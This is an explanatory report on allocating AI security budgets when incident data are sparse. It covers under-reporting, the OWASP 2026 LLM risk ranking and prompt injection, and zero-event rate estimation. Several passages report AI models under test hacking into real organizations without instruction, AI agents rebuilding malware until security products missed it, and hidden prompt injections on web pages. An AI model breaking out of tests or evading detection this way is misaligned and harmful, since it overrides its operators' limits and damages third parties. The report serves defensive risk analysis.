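# Allocating AI Security Effort When Data on the Risks Are Sparse

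## The decision: dividing a security budget among measured and unmeasured threats

AI security is protection against attacks on AI systems, attacks made with AI, and intrusions that AI systems carry out without anyone telling them to. The organizations that pay for it range from companies that train large models to ordinary businesses whose networks an attacker might enter with an AI tool. None of them can afford every defense, so they have to divide their budgets among threats, and they know far more about some threats than others. A firm may see stolen passwords every week and be able to count them, but have no recorded case of another attack it has read about in detail. There will also be attacks that nobody at the firm has thought of.

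Axios' *AI cyber threats give security leaders decision fatigue*, a news report from August 2026, found that many security leaders at major companies had new money and their boards' backing but still could not choose how to spend it. Their options included attack simulation tools, searches for software flaws, penetration tests (attempted break-ins by hired experts) and bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report flaws).

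### What AI security covers

An attacker can target an AI system simply by asking it many questions. The OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026) reports an accusation by the US company Anthropic that Chinese firms used networks of mass accounts to extract the capabilities of its Claude models. A more direct attack would be to steal a model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up the trained model.

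Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking espionage group that used AI agents to monitor whether security products detected its malware. When a product did, the agents modified and rebuilt the malware until the product no longer caught it.

Cases of AI models hacking systems without being told to drew wide attention in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had hacked into Hugging Face, a repository of AI models and data. OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident", according to *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026).

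The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) draws the boundaries differently. Its draft guidelines on AI and cybersecurity focus on securing AI systems, defending networks with AI, and thwarting attacks that use AI. Defending with AI is a method rather than a threat, and uninstructed intrusions have no focus area of their own. When a budget follows such categories, a threat that lacks its own category can easily go unfunded.

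An incident is an event in which harm or unauthorized access occurred, whether or not anyone recorded it. A threat's rate is the expected number of incidents it causes per year.

### Risk, uncertainty and threats nobody has named

The economist Frank Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, distinguished risk from uncertainty, which everyday language often confuses. He used "risk" for cases in which people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances, either by calculation, as with dice, or from statistics of past experience. He used "uncertainty" for cases in which nobody can form such a group, usually because the situation is "in a high degree unique". A company that has seen hundreds of password thefts cannot tell whose password a thief will take next, but it can predict next year's total fairly well and set money aside. Knight called this grouping of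 cases consolidation, and it is impossible for an event with no similar instances.

Knight observed that people still use numbers when they face uncertainty. Someone with a single decision to make expresses an opinion as so many successes in so many trials, then regards it like any other probability. A security manager may thus write "2% a year" beside a threat that has never occurred and treat the figure like one that comes from counting incidents. But the two figures have different sources, and errors in them would be discovered in different ways. Knight did allow that even judgments of this sort show some regularity once there are enough of them to group, which gives some room for checking the people who make them.

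A second vocabulary, which overlaps with Knight's, distinguishes known unknowns from unknown unknowns. A known unknown is a threat that someone has named but whose rate or cost is not known, while an unknown unknown is a threat that nobody deciding on the budget has thought of. Donald Rumsfeld, then US defense secretary, popularized the phrases at a press briefing in February 2002, although defense contractors were already using them in the 1960s. Barth and Schreft (2025) connect the two vocabularies in *Black Swans and Financial Stability*, a US Federal Reserve staff paper. When people can list the possible events and estimate their probabilities, they face Knight's risk. With a known unknown, they can list the events but cannot estimate the probabilities. With an unknown unknown, the list is incomplete, and they cannot assign a probability to an event they have not listed. Knight gave this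 last case little more than a sentence, adding "for completeness" occurrences so revolutionary that failing to expect them hardly counts as an error of judgment.

Barth and Schreft want a definition that does not depend on the observer. They disagree with the writer Nassim Taleb, who considers the attacks of September 11, 2001 a surprise of this kind for many people but not for those who planned them. A definition that depends on the observer is useful for dividing a budget, however, because the defender has to allocate the money and may never have considered a weakness that the attacker knows about.

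Threats also move from one category to another. Barth and Schreft point out that once an unknown unknown has happened, people know that events of its kind are possible, and it becomes a known unknown. Something close to this happened after OpenAI made its disclosure on July 21, 2026. Two days later, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic began to search 141,006 of its own test runs. It found that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organizations. The earliest case was in April, and the evidence had been in the logs for about three months before anyone had a reason to look for it. People already knew that a model might get out of a test, but neither Anthropic nor its testing partner knew that machines they believed to be sealed off had a live internet connection.

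The categories also matter for insurance. Barth and Schreft argue that markets can transfer a risk with a known probability, that they price known unknowns inaccurately, and that they cannot price an unknown unknown because nobody knows it exists. They write about financial crises, but the same reasoning applies to security. A company can insure itself against ordinary fraud much more easily than against an attack that nobody has invented yet.

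### Why the data are sparse

Even a perfect record of attacks on today's AI models, or by them, would cover a few years at most, because the systems are new. The US research organization RAND (2024) noted that AI security had until recently been mainly a commercial concern, and Anthropic ran its first cybersecurity evaluations only in February 2025. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, assembled 9,001 incidents from public databases going back to 2016, but these span every kind of harm from AI, including discrimination and false information. Most of the systems involved in the early years also differ greatly from current ones.

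The threats also change within months. In November 2025, Anthropic documented a method for running largely autonomous attacks, which it had seen in one suspected state-sponsored campaign. By September 2026, it had found the same method in use among every class of attacker it investigated, down to lone individuals. A rate calculated from 2025 incidents would describe a different population of attackers from that of 2026. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) notes that engineers who assess nuclear plants or aircraft can specify in advance most of the ways a system might fail, whereas general-purpose AI systems keep failing in ways nobody anticipated, and a jump in capability can suddenly shift the probabilities.

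A lack of reported incidents can have several causes, one of which is that victims don't report attacks they know about. In the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), only 40% of the businesses that had identified a breach or attack reported the most disruptive one to anyone outside the organization. The companies behind AI systems reported an even smaller share, fewer than 2% of the 1,901 AI incidents of all kinds that Allmendinger and colleagues matched to US securities filings. Developers hold detailed logs of their own failures, but *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI, points out that those logs stay inside each company, leaving outsiders with public information that is biased and lacks detail.

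Some victims do not know they were breached. Anthropic was able to reach two of the three organizations that Claude had entered, and neither had noticed. Anthropic's first search also missed a fourth case, which the company revealed in September, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Even when someone records an attack, the record may omit AI's role. Jackson and colleagues note that the common trackers of software vulnerabilities typically leave it out. A low count of attacks can also result from good defenses rather than low risk.

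Finally, the worst outcomes are rare or have not happened. In the UK government survey, the median business put the cost of its most disruptive breach at £0, and the figure at the 95th percentile was only £4,000. The survey's statisticians add that very costly cases do occur but are too rare and varied for a survey of this size to measure easily. There may be no thefts of a leading model's weights to measure. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב*, an Israeli account of a Financial Times investigation in December 2026, found no evidence in that reporting that Chinese hackers had managed to steal the models of OpenAI or Anthropic. This is limited reassurance, because a thief can copy a file and leave the original in place, so a theft could go unnoticed. Expert estimates fill only part of the gap. RAND judged that an amateur might have less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the software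 that runs a model, and the most capable state more than 80%. These are chances of success for someone who tries, so they can't be turned into a rate of successful attacks without knowing how often anyone tries.

### Two positions

Some people would use incident data to divide the budget. On this view, a company should count the attacks it and others suffer, find out which weaknesses the attackers used, pay first for the defenses that close those weaknesses, and move the money when the counts change. A threat with no recorded incidents gets little funding until some are recorded. In a similar spirit, Snehal Antani, who runs the security firm Horizon3.ai, told Axios that companies should put more into fundamentals such as threat detection, incident response and repair, and should not expect AI laboratories to sell them an easy fix.

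Others would guard against very large harms before the data exist. In 2024 RAND urged AI laboratories to protect their model weights immediately, with measures such as keeping all copies on a few closely monitored systems and giving fewer people access. It also described defenses that were not yet feasible but that it expected laboratories to need against the most capable states. Anthropic has taken this approach, postponing the training of its next model by at least six weeks and moving dozens of employees to security work, according to ynet. This position responds to the problem that AI capabilities advance faster than evidence about their risks, which the International AI Safety Report calls the "evidence dilemma", according to TechInformed.

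### An invented company

The two positions are easier to compare with numbers. Suppose a company that trains AI models and sells access to them has $20 million a year to spend on security. Every figure about the company here is invented, mostly to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Threat (all figures invented) | Incidents on record | Loss per incident | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: stolen account credentials | 50 a year | $100,000 | $5 million |
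| B: theft of model weights | None in five years | $500 million | $500 million × an unknown rate |
| C: whatever nobody has listed | No entry | Unknown | Unknown |

Threat A is a risk in Knight's sense because its 50 incidents a year form a group. At $100,000 each, the expected loss is $5 million a year. The flat $100,000 is a simplification. Anthropic describes a real case in which a criminal went from a single stolen developer token, a kind of digital key, to full administrative control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A theft of credentials could therefore be the first step in a theft of weights, and a defense against A might also lower the rate of B. The invented company treats the two threats as separate.

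Threat B is a known unknown. The company can describe it, and outsiders can partly assess how well real firms would resist it. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), which also draws on the Financial Times, puts OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below the third of RAND's five security levels, good enough against conventional attacks but not against espionage by the most capable states. In practice, the size of the loss would be disputable. Whoever stole the weights could gain many of the model's capabilities without paying billions to train it, and could run it without its developer's safeguards, so part of the harm would fall on people outside the company. Fixing the loss at $500 million leaves only the rate unknown, but the rate alone can change the decision. If such a theft happens once in a hundred years on average, B costs $5 million a year, the same as A. If it happens once in ten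 years, B costs $50 million a year, two and a half times the entire security budget. Five years without an incident are consistent with either rate.

The company can buy a measure that would halve the rate of B, whatever that rate is, for $8 million a year. A real laboratory would have to consider more than spending on equipment and salaries, because stricter access controls and tighter handling of research data could slow development, as ProtoThema notes.

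No one can estimate a rate or a loss for threat C, because no one knows what the threat is. The company can still spend money on it, through measures that help regardless of what goes wrong. Barth and Schreft call the aim of such spending resilience, the ability to take a shock without damage that threatens survival. If the company buys the $8 million measure against B, it has $12 million left for A and C.

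## How incidents become records, and which ones go missing

The invented company's counts of stolen credentials and stolen weights include only the thefts it discovered. Before using these counts in a budget, the company has to estimate how many incidents occurred for each one recorded. That ratio depends on what happens between an attempted attack and an entry in a database.

### From attempts to records

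An attempt becomes an incident when it succeeds despite the defenses. For the incident to enter the incident record, somebody has to notice it, somebody has to report it outside the organization, and whoever keeps the record has to classify it correctly. The number of records per year is then a product:

records = attempts × share that succeed × share noticed × share reported × share classified

The table shows three threats that attract the same number of attempts. Each share is a fraction of what got through the previous stage, so the share reported is the fraction of *noticed* incidents that somebody reported.

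| Stage (all figures invented) | Weak defenses, visible attack | Strong defenses, visible attack | Weak defenses, hidden attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Succeed | 2%, or 200 | 0.2%, or 20 | 2%, or 200 |
| Noticed | 50%, or 100 | 50%, or 10 | 20%, or 40 |
| Reported | 40%, or 40 | 40%, or 4 | 20%, or 8 |
| Classified | 50%, or 20 | 50%, or 2 | 25%, or 2 |

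The visible attack on weak defenses leaves 20 records a year, while the other two attacks leave 2 each. The attack on strong defenses leaves fewer records because it succeeds only 20 times, compared with 200 times against weak defenses. The hidden attack also succeeds 200 times, but almost all of those incidents go unrecorded. Someone who sees only the record counts in the bottom row cannot tell a threat that caused 20 incidents from one that caused 200.

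Threats can still be ranked correctly by their counts if the last three shares are about the same for each threat, because the shares then cancel out. Estimating the actual number of incidents is harder. For the hidden attack, it means dividing the 2 records by 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.25, or 0.01, to get back to 200. If each share could be off by a factor of two, the estimate could be off by a factor of eight.

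Real reporting shares vary even more. The UK survey's 40% for breached businesses and the figure of under 2% for US securities filings measure different kinds of report, but they differ by a factor of more than 20, so the completeness of a record depends heavily on which reporting channel it draws from. The shares also depend on the type of attack, because a criminal who demands a ransom has to reveal the attack to the victim, while a spy who copies a file has good reason to hide it.

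### OWASP's ranking for 2026

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that publishes free security guidance, had to decide how far to trust such counts when it updated its list of the ten most serious risks to applications that use large language models (LLMs). Earlier editions relied on a vote among practitioners. The latest edition, released on August 3, also used incident data (OWASP, 2026).

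Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told ReversingLabs, a software security company, that the project gathered 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. The classifiers it built to read and sort the records found enough detail in 6,639 of them, and the other 1,075, about 14%, were dropped. The vote made up 75% of the ranking and the incidents 25%, according to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10*. The project leads did not want "one noisy year of data" to overturn the judgment of people who do the work.

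Respan (2026), a company that sells testing tools for AI applications, sets out the new list beside the old one:

| 2026 | 2025 | Risk | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Prompt injection | Input that changes a model's behavior in ways the developer did not intend |
| 2 | 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Confidential data that leaves through a channel nobody authorized |
| 3 | 6 | Excessive agency | Tools, permissions or independence beyond what an AI system's task needs |
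| 4 | 3 | Supply chain | Compromised data, models or components from outside |
| 5 | 4 | Data and model poisoning | Tampering with the data or training that shapes a model |
| 6 | 10 | Unbounded consumption | Uncontrolled use that runs up costs, blocks the service or lets someone clone the model |
| 7 | 9 | Misinformation | False or misleading output that a person or program relies on |
| 8 | 7 | Hidden context exposure (formerly system prompt leakage) | Extraction of instructions and other material that users are not meant to see |
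| 9 | 8 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Flaws in the similarity search that selects what a model reads |
| 10 | 5 | Improper output handling | Passing a model's output to other software without checking it |

Prompt injection ranked first in the vote but would have fallen outside the top ten by incident count alone. OWASP attributes the difference to what it calls a defense effect, in which strong defenses, rather than low risk, keep the incident count low.

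A simple weighted average of ranks would not have kept prompt injection in first place. With a rank of 1 in the vote and 11 or worse by incidents, it would average at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11, or 3.5. Sensitive information disclosure, which ranked about the same in the vote and by incidents, would average about 2 and move ahead of it. So either the final order reflected the size of prompt injection's lead in the vote, or the project leads judged that the incident count was misleading. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an analysis by a company that sells application security tools, gives the defense effect as the main reason prompt injection ranks first. If that is right, the ranking depends on whether the effect is real.

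Misinformation had the opposite pattern, with practitioners ranking it near the bottom and the incident count placing it near the top. This was the widest gap on the list. Incidents carried only a quarter of the weight, but that was enough to help misinformation move up two places. An entry ranked tenth in the vote and second by incidents, for example, would have a weighted average rank of 8. OWASP's project leads attribute the high incident count to companies now feeding models' answers straight into other programs, where a wrong answer can lead to a wrong action. In an example from Invicti, a coding assistant reports a critical flaw that does not exist, and an engineer spends three hours looking for it.

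*RealHarm* (2025), a dataset of publicly reported failures of AI applications, also found misinformation to be the most frequent hazard. But misinformation is probably overrepresented in public reports, because anyone who uses a chatbot can see a false answer and post it, while the customers of a company that leaks data through its AI system may never find out. Many false answers also involve no attacker or intrusion, and a high count of those is a better reason to spend on reliability than on AI security.

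Excessive agency rose because it ranked high both among the practitioners and in the incident data. Jeremy London of Keeper Security, a password management company, told ReversingLabs that most LLM applications in 2024 were simple chat interfaces or tools that performed a single step. By 2026, agents with memory, file access and the ability to carry out long tasks had become normal. Some of the rise in incidents may therefore come from more agents being in use, even if each agent is no more dangerous than before. Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, disputes the ranking, arguing that an AI system needs agency to find and repair its own weaknesses and that restricting it could leave an organization less secure.

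Unbounded consumption rose four places, the most of any entry, mainly because practitioners now worry more about costs. The entry also includes model theft by cloning, which had its own place on the list in 2023. A company worried about model theft therefore cannot tell from the ranking how much of the concern is about theft rather than large bills.

A risk can fall in rank without shrinking. Improper output handling dropped from fifth to tenth while OWASP broadened the entry to cover more kinds of failure. Advait Patel, a security engineer who created another OWASP tool, told ReversingLabs that it fell because the risks above it had become more urgent. The security writer Daniel Miessler has argued that OWASP's lists are the work of a few experts with "sporadic and biased data", and that OWASP should say so openly, though he thinks the results are usually good. The 2026 edition partly meets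 his demand by publishing the weights and the disagreements.

### Is the defense effect real?

A low count of prompt injection incidents has at least three possible explanations. Attackers may try often but seldom succeed because defenses are strong. They may have little interest so far and make few serious attempts. Or attacks may succeed without anyone noticing them, reporting them or classifying them as prompt injection.

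Records of successful attacks are not enough to distinguish between these explanations, but other evidence could help. Companies that filter the input to their models could publish how many attempted attacks they block. Testers could also send the same 1,000 attacks to two copies of a system, one with its defenses and one without. If 300 succeeded against the unprotected copy and 3 against the protected one, the defenses would be cutting successes by a factor of 100. If 3 succeeded against each, the low success rate would be due to weak attacks rather than the defenses. Comparing organizations would also help, because if defenses are preventing incidents, the remaining incidents should be concentrated among poorly defended organizations.

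OWASP's 7,714 records don't show how many attacks defenses stopped, because vulnerability and harm databases list flaws and harms, not blocked attempts. OWASP's report argues that "teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Teams are certainly making that effort. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026), for example, describes protecting Google's office software as ongoing work on a problem that is never permanently solved. But this effort is evidence that teams take the threat seriously, not that their defenses work, because they could work just as hard on defenses that did very little.

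Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. If so, the models' own resistance can hardly explain a low incident count. The defense effect could still come from the systems around the models. OWASP advises developers to assume that a model will be fooled and to limit what it can reach. If a fooled model can reach nothing important, the attack causes no harm and gives no unauthorized access, so it doesn't produce an incident. This version of the defense effect is consistent with Wilson's comments, but it needs separate evidence on how often fooled models go on to cause damage.

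The best public evidence on attempts comes from Google's *AI threats in the wild* (April 2026). Google's researchers searched a large archive of the public web for known patterns of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system will read. Most looked like experiments or pranks by individual website owners, and even the potentially destructive attempts seemed unlikely to succeed. Detections in the malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, a pace that would triple them within a year if it continued.

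These results support the view that attackers had not yet made a serious effort more than the view that defenses were holding them off. But they cover only part of the problem. Google notes that the archive leaves out the major social media sites, and a scan of web pages cannot find instructions in emails or private documents. A search for known patterns will also miss new ones. Researchers at the security company Forcepoint likewise found no sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. But they did find the same injection templates on several websites, which suggested to them that some attackers share organized tools.

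Classification may explain part of the low count too. Vulnerability databases mostly list flaws in particular products, which the maker can then fix. Prompt injection fits this format poorly because it exploits a weakness common to LLM applications in general. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo told ReversingLabs that a model receives instructions and data through the same channel. The categories also overlap. OWASP's entry for excessive agency covers damaging actions whatever caused the model to misbehave, so when an injected instruction makes an agent delete files, someone classifying the incident could reasonably choose prompt injection or excessive agency. Some incidents missing from the count for prompt injection, which is first on the list, may therefore be recorded under excessive agency, which is third.

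It is plausible but unproven that defenses are keeping the incident count low, so a company should not budget as if this were established. If it is true, a company that cuts its defenses will suffer more attacks. If attackers have not tried hard yet, the company could spend less for now and watch for a change. If successful attacks are going unseen, it should spend more on detection.

### What the incident databases contain

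OWASP drew on collections that other people maintain for other purposes. The AI Incident Database, run by the Responsible AI Collaborative, catalogs harms from AI, mostly from news reports. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor gathers news stories automatically. AIAAIC includes controversies about AI and algorithms as well as incidents. MITRE ATLAS contains case studies of attacks on AI systems, while the CVE catalog lists known software flaws, whether or not an attacker has used them. Companies don't regularly supply internal data to any of these collections, so a breach that a company handles quietly will usually be missing from all of them.

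Incident databases also contain entries that are not incidents. One page of the OECD's incident monitor, *Gartner Warns of Rising Security Incidents in Generative AI Applications by 2028* (2026), records a forecast by the research firm Gartner that 25% of companies' generative AI applications would suffer at least five minor security incidents a year by 2028, up from 9% in 2025. Under the monitor's rules, such an item can count as a "hazard". Anyone who counts every entry as harm will therefore include predictions of harm, and their total will grow when journalists write more about AI risk.

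Collections that specialize in security have a similar problem. A public dataset called *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* combines the sources above with company threat reports, academic papers and security blogs. Its definition of an incident covers real breaches, published software flaws, attacks demonstrated by researchers and test findings. It has one entry for each type of probe in garak, a program that scans language models for weaknesses. By June 2026 the dataset contained 7,725 "real-world and research" incidents. That total includes both real attacks and the other kinds of entry, but users can separate them using each entry's category and a label showing how carefully it was vetted.

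The *AI Security Incident Tracker* from PointGuard AI, a security vendor, likewise lists demonstrations by researchers alongside the break-in at Hugging Face. Demonstrations are useful to defenders because they prove that an attack is possible. Defenders can infer almost nothing from them about how often such attacks happen, because the number published depends on researchers' interest and skill.

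Merging databases creates further errors. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* combines two entries if they share a CVE number, a source identifier or a web address, or if their titles are similar and their dates fall within a year of each other. One widely reported incident appears several times if the matching is too strict, while similar attacks on different victims are combined if it is too loose. OWASP's quarterly roundups of AI exploits avoid this problem by describing a few selected cases, six in the second quarter of 2026, but they can't be used to calculate how often incidents occur.

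Lists of software flaws also reflect how hard people have looked for them. A column in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, warns against judging a project's security by the number of flaws its developers have fixed, because a long list may result from unusually thorough searching. An AI product with no recorded flaws may be secure, or nobody may have examined it.

### Surveys and the definition of an incident

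Surveys can capture incidents that never appear in the news. Check Point, a security company, surveyed 1,042 cybersecurity and IT professionals and published the results in May 2026. According to IT Brew's *54% of cybersecurity and IT pros faced 'AI-related security incident'*, 54% said they had experienced an AI-related security incident, and 24% could not tell because they lacked visibility into their systems. The remaining 22% had not, as far as they knew. The true share could be between 54% and 78%, depending on how many of the 24% had an incident, or higher if some of the 22% were mistaken.

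The 54% comes to about 560 people. If each of them had a single, separate incident, this one sample would supply about 7% as many incidents as OWASP collected in total from public databases. This probably means both that very few such events reach the databases and that the two sources count different things.

Check Point defined incidents broadly. The most common type, at 41%, was unauthorized or "shadow" use of AI, such as an employee using an unapproved chatbot, which need not cause any harm or give anyone access to company systems. Attacks with AI-generated content followed at 37%, and leaks of sensitive data to or through AI services at 32%. If these percentages refer to all respondents, excluding shadow use could reduce the headline figure from 54% to as low as 37%.

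Data from the telecommunications company Verizon, also reported by IT Brew, suggest that respondents also missed a good deal of shadow use. Verizon found that 67% of users reached AI services from company devices through non-company accounts. At that rate, almost every organization with more than a handful of AI users would have some shadow use, yet only 41% of Check Point's respondents reported any. The two studies cover different people and define the behavior differently, but many respondents probably had an "incident" under Check Point's definition without knowing it.

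Gartner's estimate for 2025, 9%, is the share of applications that had at least five minor incidents in a year, while Check Point's figure is the share of people who had experienced at least one incident of any size. Gartner's lower figure therefore doesn't show that AI incidents are much rarer than Check Point found. Converting one figure into the other would require knowing how many AI applications each respondent's employer runs and how the incidents are spread among them. Neither figure is an incident rate, because each application or person that meets the threshold counts once, regardless of the number of incidents.

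### Intrusions that companies found once they looked

Intrusions by models under test, a new category of incident, entered the record within about two months in the summer of 2026. OpenAI disclosed an incident involving Hugging Face on July 21, and Anthropic disclosed incidents involving its Claude models on July 30. Meta confirmed a similar case in August, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, and Google followed in September, according to The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*. Anthropic had added a fourth case by September 9.

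Anthropic's earliest case dates from April, but a chart of disclosures by month would show these cases as a sudden outbreak in July after a long period with nothing. The company disclosed its cases just a week after it started searching. Before that search, it had noticed none of the intrusions, so the record would have stayed empty however many there had been.

Models had also become more capable by the summer, and the true number of intrusions may have risen. Disclosure dates cannot show whether it did, but databases often use them. PointGuard AI's tracker dates the Hugging Face break-in to July 21, the day OpenAI announced it. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* has separate fields for incident and disclosure dates, which would let a user chart incidents by either date where both are known.

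Anthropic's search is more informative than a database entry because the number of test runs examined is known, so a rate of incidents can be calculated. The search also gives a rough estimate of the share of incidents that get noticed. Anthropic first found three of the four cases now known, so it missed at least a quarter of them even with complete logs and a specific reason to look.

### Reporting laws and proposals

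Laws that require companies to report incidents mainly affect the share of noticed incidents that get reported. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The definition is narrow. Theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, so the invented company could have its weights stolen and lose $500 million without having to report the theft as a critical safety incident. The law calls for yearly anonymized summaries starting in 2027, so it has not yet produced public figures that could be used to estimate a rate.

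Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required companies to report serious incidents involving the most powerful general-purpose models to the EU's AI Office. Those reports do not automatically enter a public record.

Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes that the United States adopt a much broader reporting duty. Before releasing an advanced model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. An incident would then be any event that weakens a claim in that argument. Suppose a developer claims that its model cannot help a person without security training find and exploit software flaws in a realistic setting. Evidence that the model can do so would count as an incident, even if nobody had used it to attack anyone. The developer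 would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering the incident, and the agency could investigate the cause and require all relevant developers to improve their defenses.

Ortega, who works at the AI safety organization Apollo Research, borrows the idea of including near misses from US rules for aviation, nuclear power and dangerous biological research. When serious harm is rare, near misses give regulators something to count because they happen more often. But developers write their own claims, so one that makes few or vague claims would have fewer incidents to report than a competitor that makes many precise ones, and the two companies' counts would not be comparable.

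The proposal covers only publicly available models, so an intrusion by a model still in testing could fall outside it. The 24-hour deadline also would not have revealed Anthropic's April case any sooner, because the 24 hours start when a developer discovers an incident. Ortega suggests that customers and other companies might also need a way to file reports, which would help with incidents that they can see and the developer cannot.

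## Estimating a rate from few incidents or none

Dividing the number of incidents by the number of years gives a rate of zero whenever there have been no incidents, however long the record. The invented company has discovered no theft of its model weights in five years, so it would get the same estimate as a company founded last week. That estimate would justify spending nothing on threat B. Doctors and drug regulators have faced this problem for decades, and their simplest remedy accounts for the length of the record.

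### The rule of three

Suppose that thefts happen independently of one another, at a constant average rate of λ a year. Their number over T years then follows a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of no thefts at all is e^(−λT). The higher the rate, the less likely a clean record becomes. By convention, statisticians look for the rate at which the clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

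e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λT = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and λ ≈ 3/T

Under the rule of three, five years without a theft give an upper bound of 3/5, or 0.6 thefts a year. At $500 million per theft, the expected loss could be as high as $300 million a year, 15 times the company's security budget.

The medical version counts patients instead of years. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) presented it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* for surgeons who were reporting operations without deaths or complications. If none of n patients has had a complication, the risk could still be as high as 3/n. This version is accurate only with more than about 30 patients, a restriction that does not apply when exposure is measured in continuous time.

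The bound means that if the true rate were 0.6 or more, five clean years would happen at most 5% of the time. This is not the same as a 95% probability that the rate is below 0.6. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, by Quigley, Revie and Dawson, treats the bound as a worst case and proposes 2/(5n) as a single estimate instead. For threat B, that gives 0.08 thefts a year and an expected loss of $40 million. In medicine, regulators use the rule to assign frequencies to side effects that never appeared in a drug's trials. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that treating the bound as an estimate in this way can make those side effects look more common than they are.

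Five years without a theft are also weak evidence. If thefts happen once in a hundred years on average, the chance of such a record is 95%. If they happen once in ten years, it is still 61%. The record is therefore only about 1.6 times as likely at the lower rate, although the expected losses differ by a factor of ten. Lowering the upper bound to one theft in a hundred years would take 300 years without a theft. Sixty similar companies could accumulate those in five years, but far fewer than 60 companies have weights this valuable. Those companies also differ in their defenses and in who wants to rob them, which makes it hard to assemble Knight's group of similar cases.

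Quigley and colleagues also warn that combining several bounds compounds the pessimism. Suppose the company lists ten ways to steal its weights, none of which has happened in five years. If each has a bound of 0.6 thefts a year, adding them up gives 6. But the company has seen no thefts of any kind in those five years, so the bound on the total is also 0.6. The sum is ten times higher only because the threat was split into ten categories, which added no new information.

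All of this assumes that the company would have noticed a theft. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises those who see a count of zero to ask how thoroughly anyone looked and for how long. If the company would notice only one theft in five, the bound of 0.6 a year applies to noticed thefts, and the bound on actual thefts is 3 a year.

### The Bayesian estimate and its prior

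A budget needs a single expected loss, and for that the company has to say what it believed before the five years began. Bayesian statistics expresses the belief as a prior, a probability distribution over possible rates, and updates it with the observed count. The convenient prior for a Poisson rate is a gamma distribution with two parameters, a and b. After k incidents in T years, the updated distribution is again a gamma, with parameters a + k and b + T, and the average rate is:

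(a + k) / (b + T)

The prior therefore has the same effect as adding an imaginary record of a incidents in b years to the company's real one. With k = 0 and T = 5, the numerator comes entirely from the prior.

Two standard priors are meant to express ignorance about the rate. The flat prior (a = 1, b = 0) treats all rates as equally plausible. The Jeffreys prior (a = ½, b = 0) comes from a rule that gives equivalent answers whether the analyst works with the rate or a transformation of it, such as the average time between thefts. The table adds a third, invented prior for a company that believes such thefts happen about once in a hundred years.

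| Prior | Imaginary record | Estimated rate of threat B | Expected loss per year | Yearly saving from the $8 million measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 1 theft in 0 years | 0.2 | $100 million | $50 million |
| Jeffreys | ½ theft in 0 years | 0.1 | $50 million | $25 million |
| Informed (invented) | 1 theft in 100 years | 0.0095 | $4.8 million | $2.4 million |

The two uninformative priors give estimates that differ by a factor of two, or $50 million a year. The measure that halves the rate of threat B is worth buying under either of them, but not under the informed prior. All three companies have the same five years of data, so their decisions differ only because they chose different priors.

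The prior matters less as incidents accumulate. For threat A, with 250 stolen credentials in five years, the flat prior gives 50.2 a year and the Jeffreys prior 50.1. A single theft of weights would raise the estimates for threat B to 0.4 and 0.3, which are closer in proportion than before. But a strong prior can outweigh the evidence for a long time. The company with the informed prior would still refuse the measure after two thefts. It would change its decision only after a third theft within the five years, when its losses had reached $1.5 billion.

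Statisticians disagree about which default prior is best. For detectors that register no events, Semkow (2023) compared several uniform and reference priors and preferred one based on maximum entropy because it had the smallest bias. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) used a Jeffreys prior so that a count of zero misbehaviors would not produce a forecast of zero. They chose it over a flat prior because it adds half as many imaginary events to the data.

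Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, object to defaults of this kind altogether. They argue that with no events in the data, the usual "noninformative" priors give answers too different for the analysis to be called objective. These priors are also often absurd as beliefs. Under a flat prior on a yearly rate, a rate between 1,000 and 1,001 thefts is as plausible as one between 0 and 1. Winkler and colleagues recommend basing the prior on whatever is known and reporting the whole resulting distribution.

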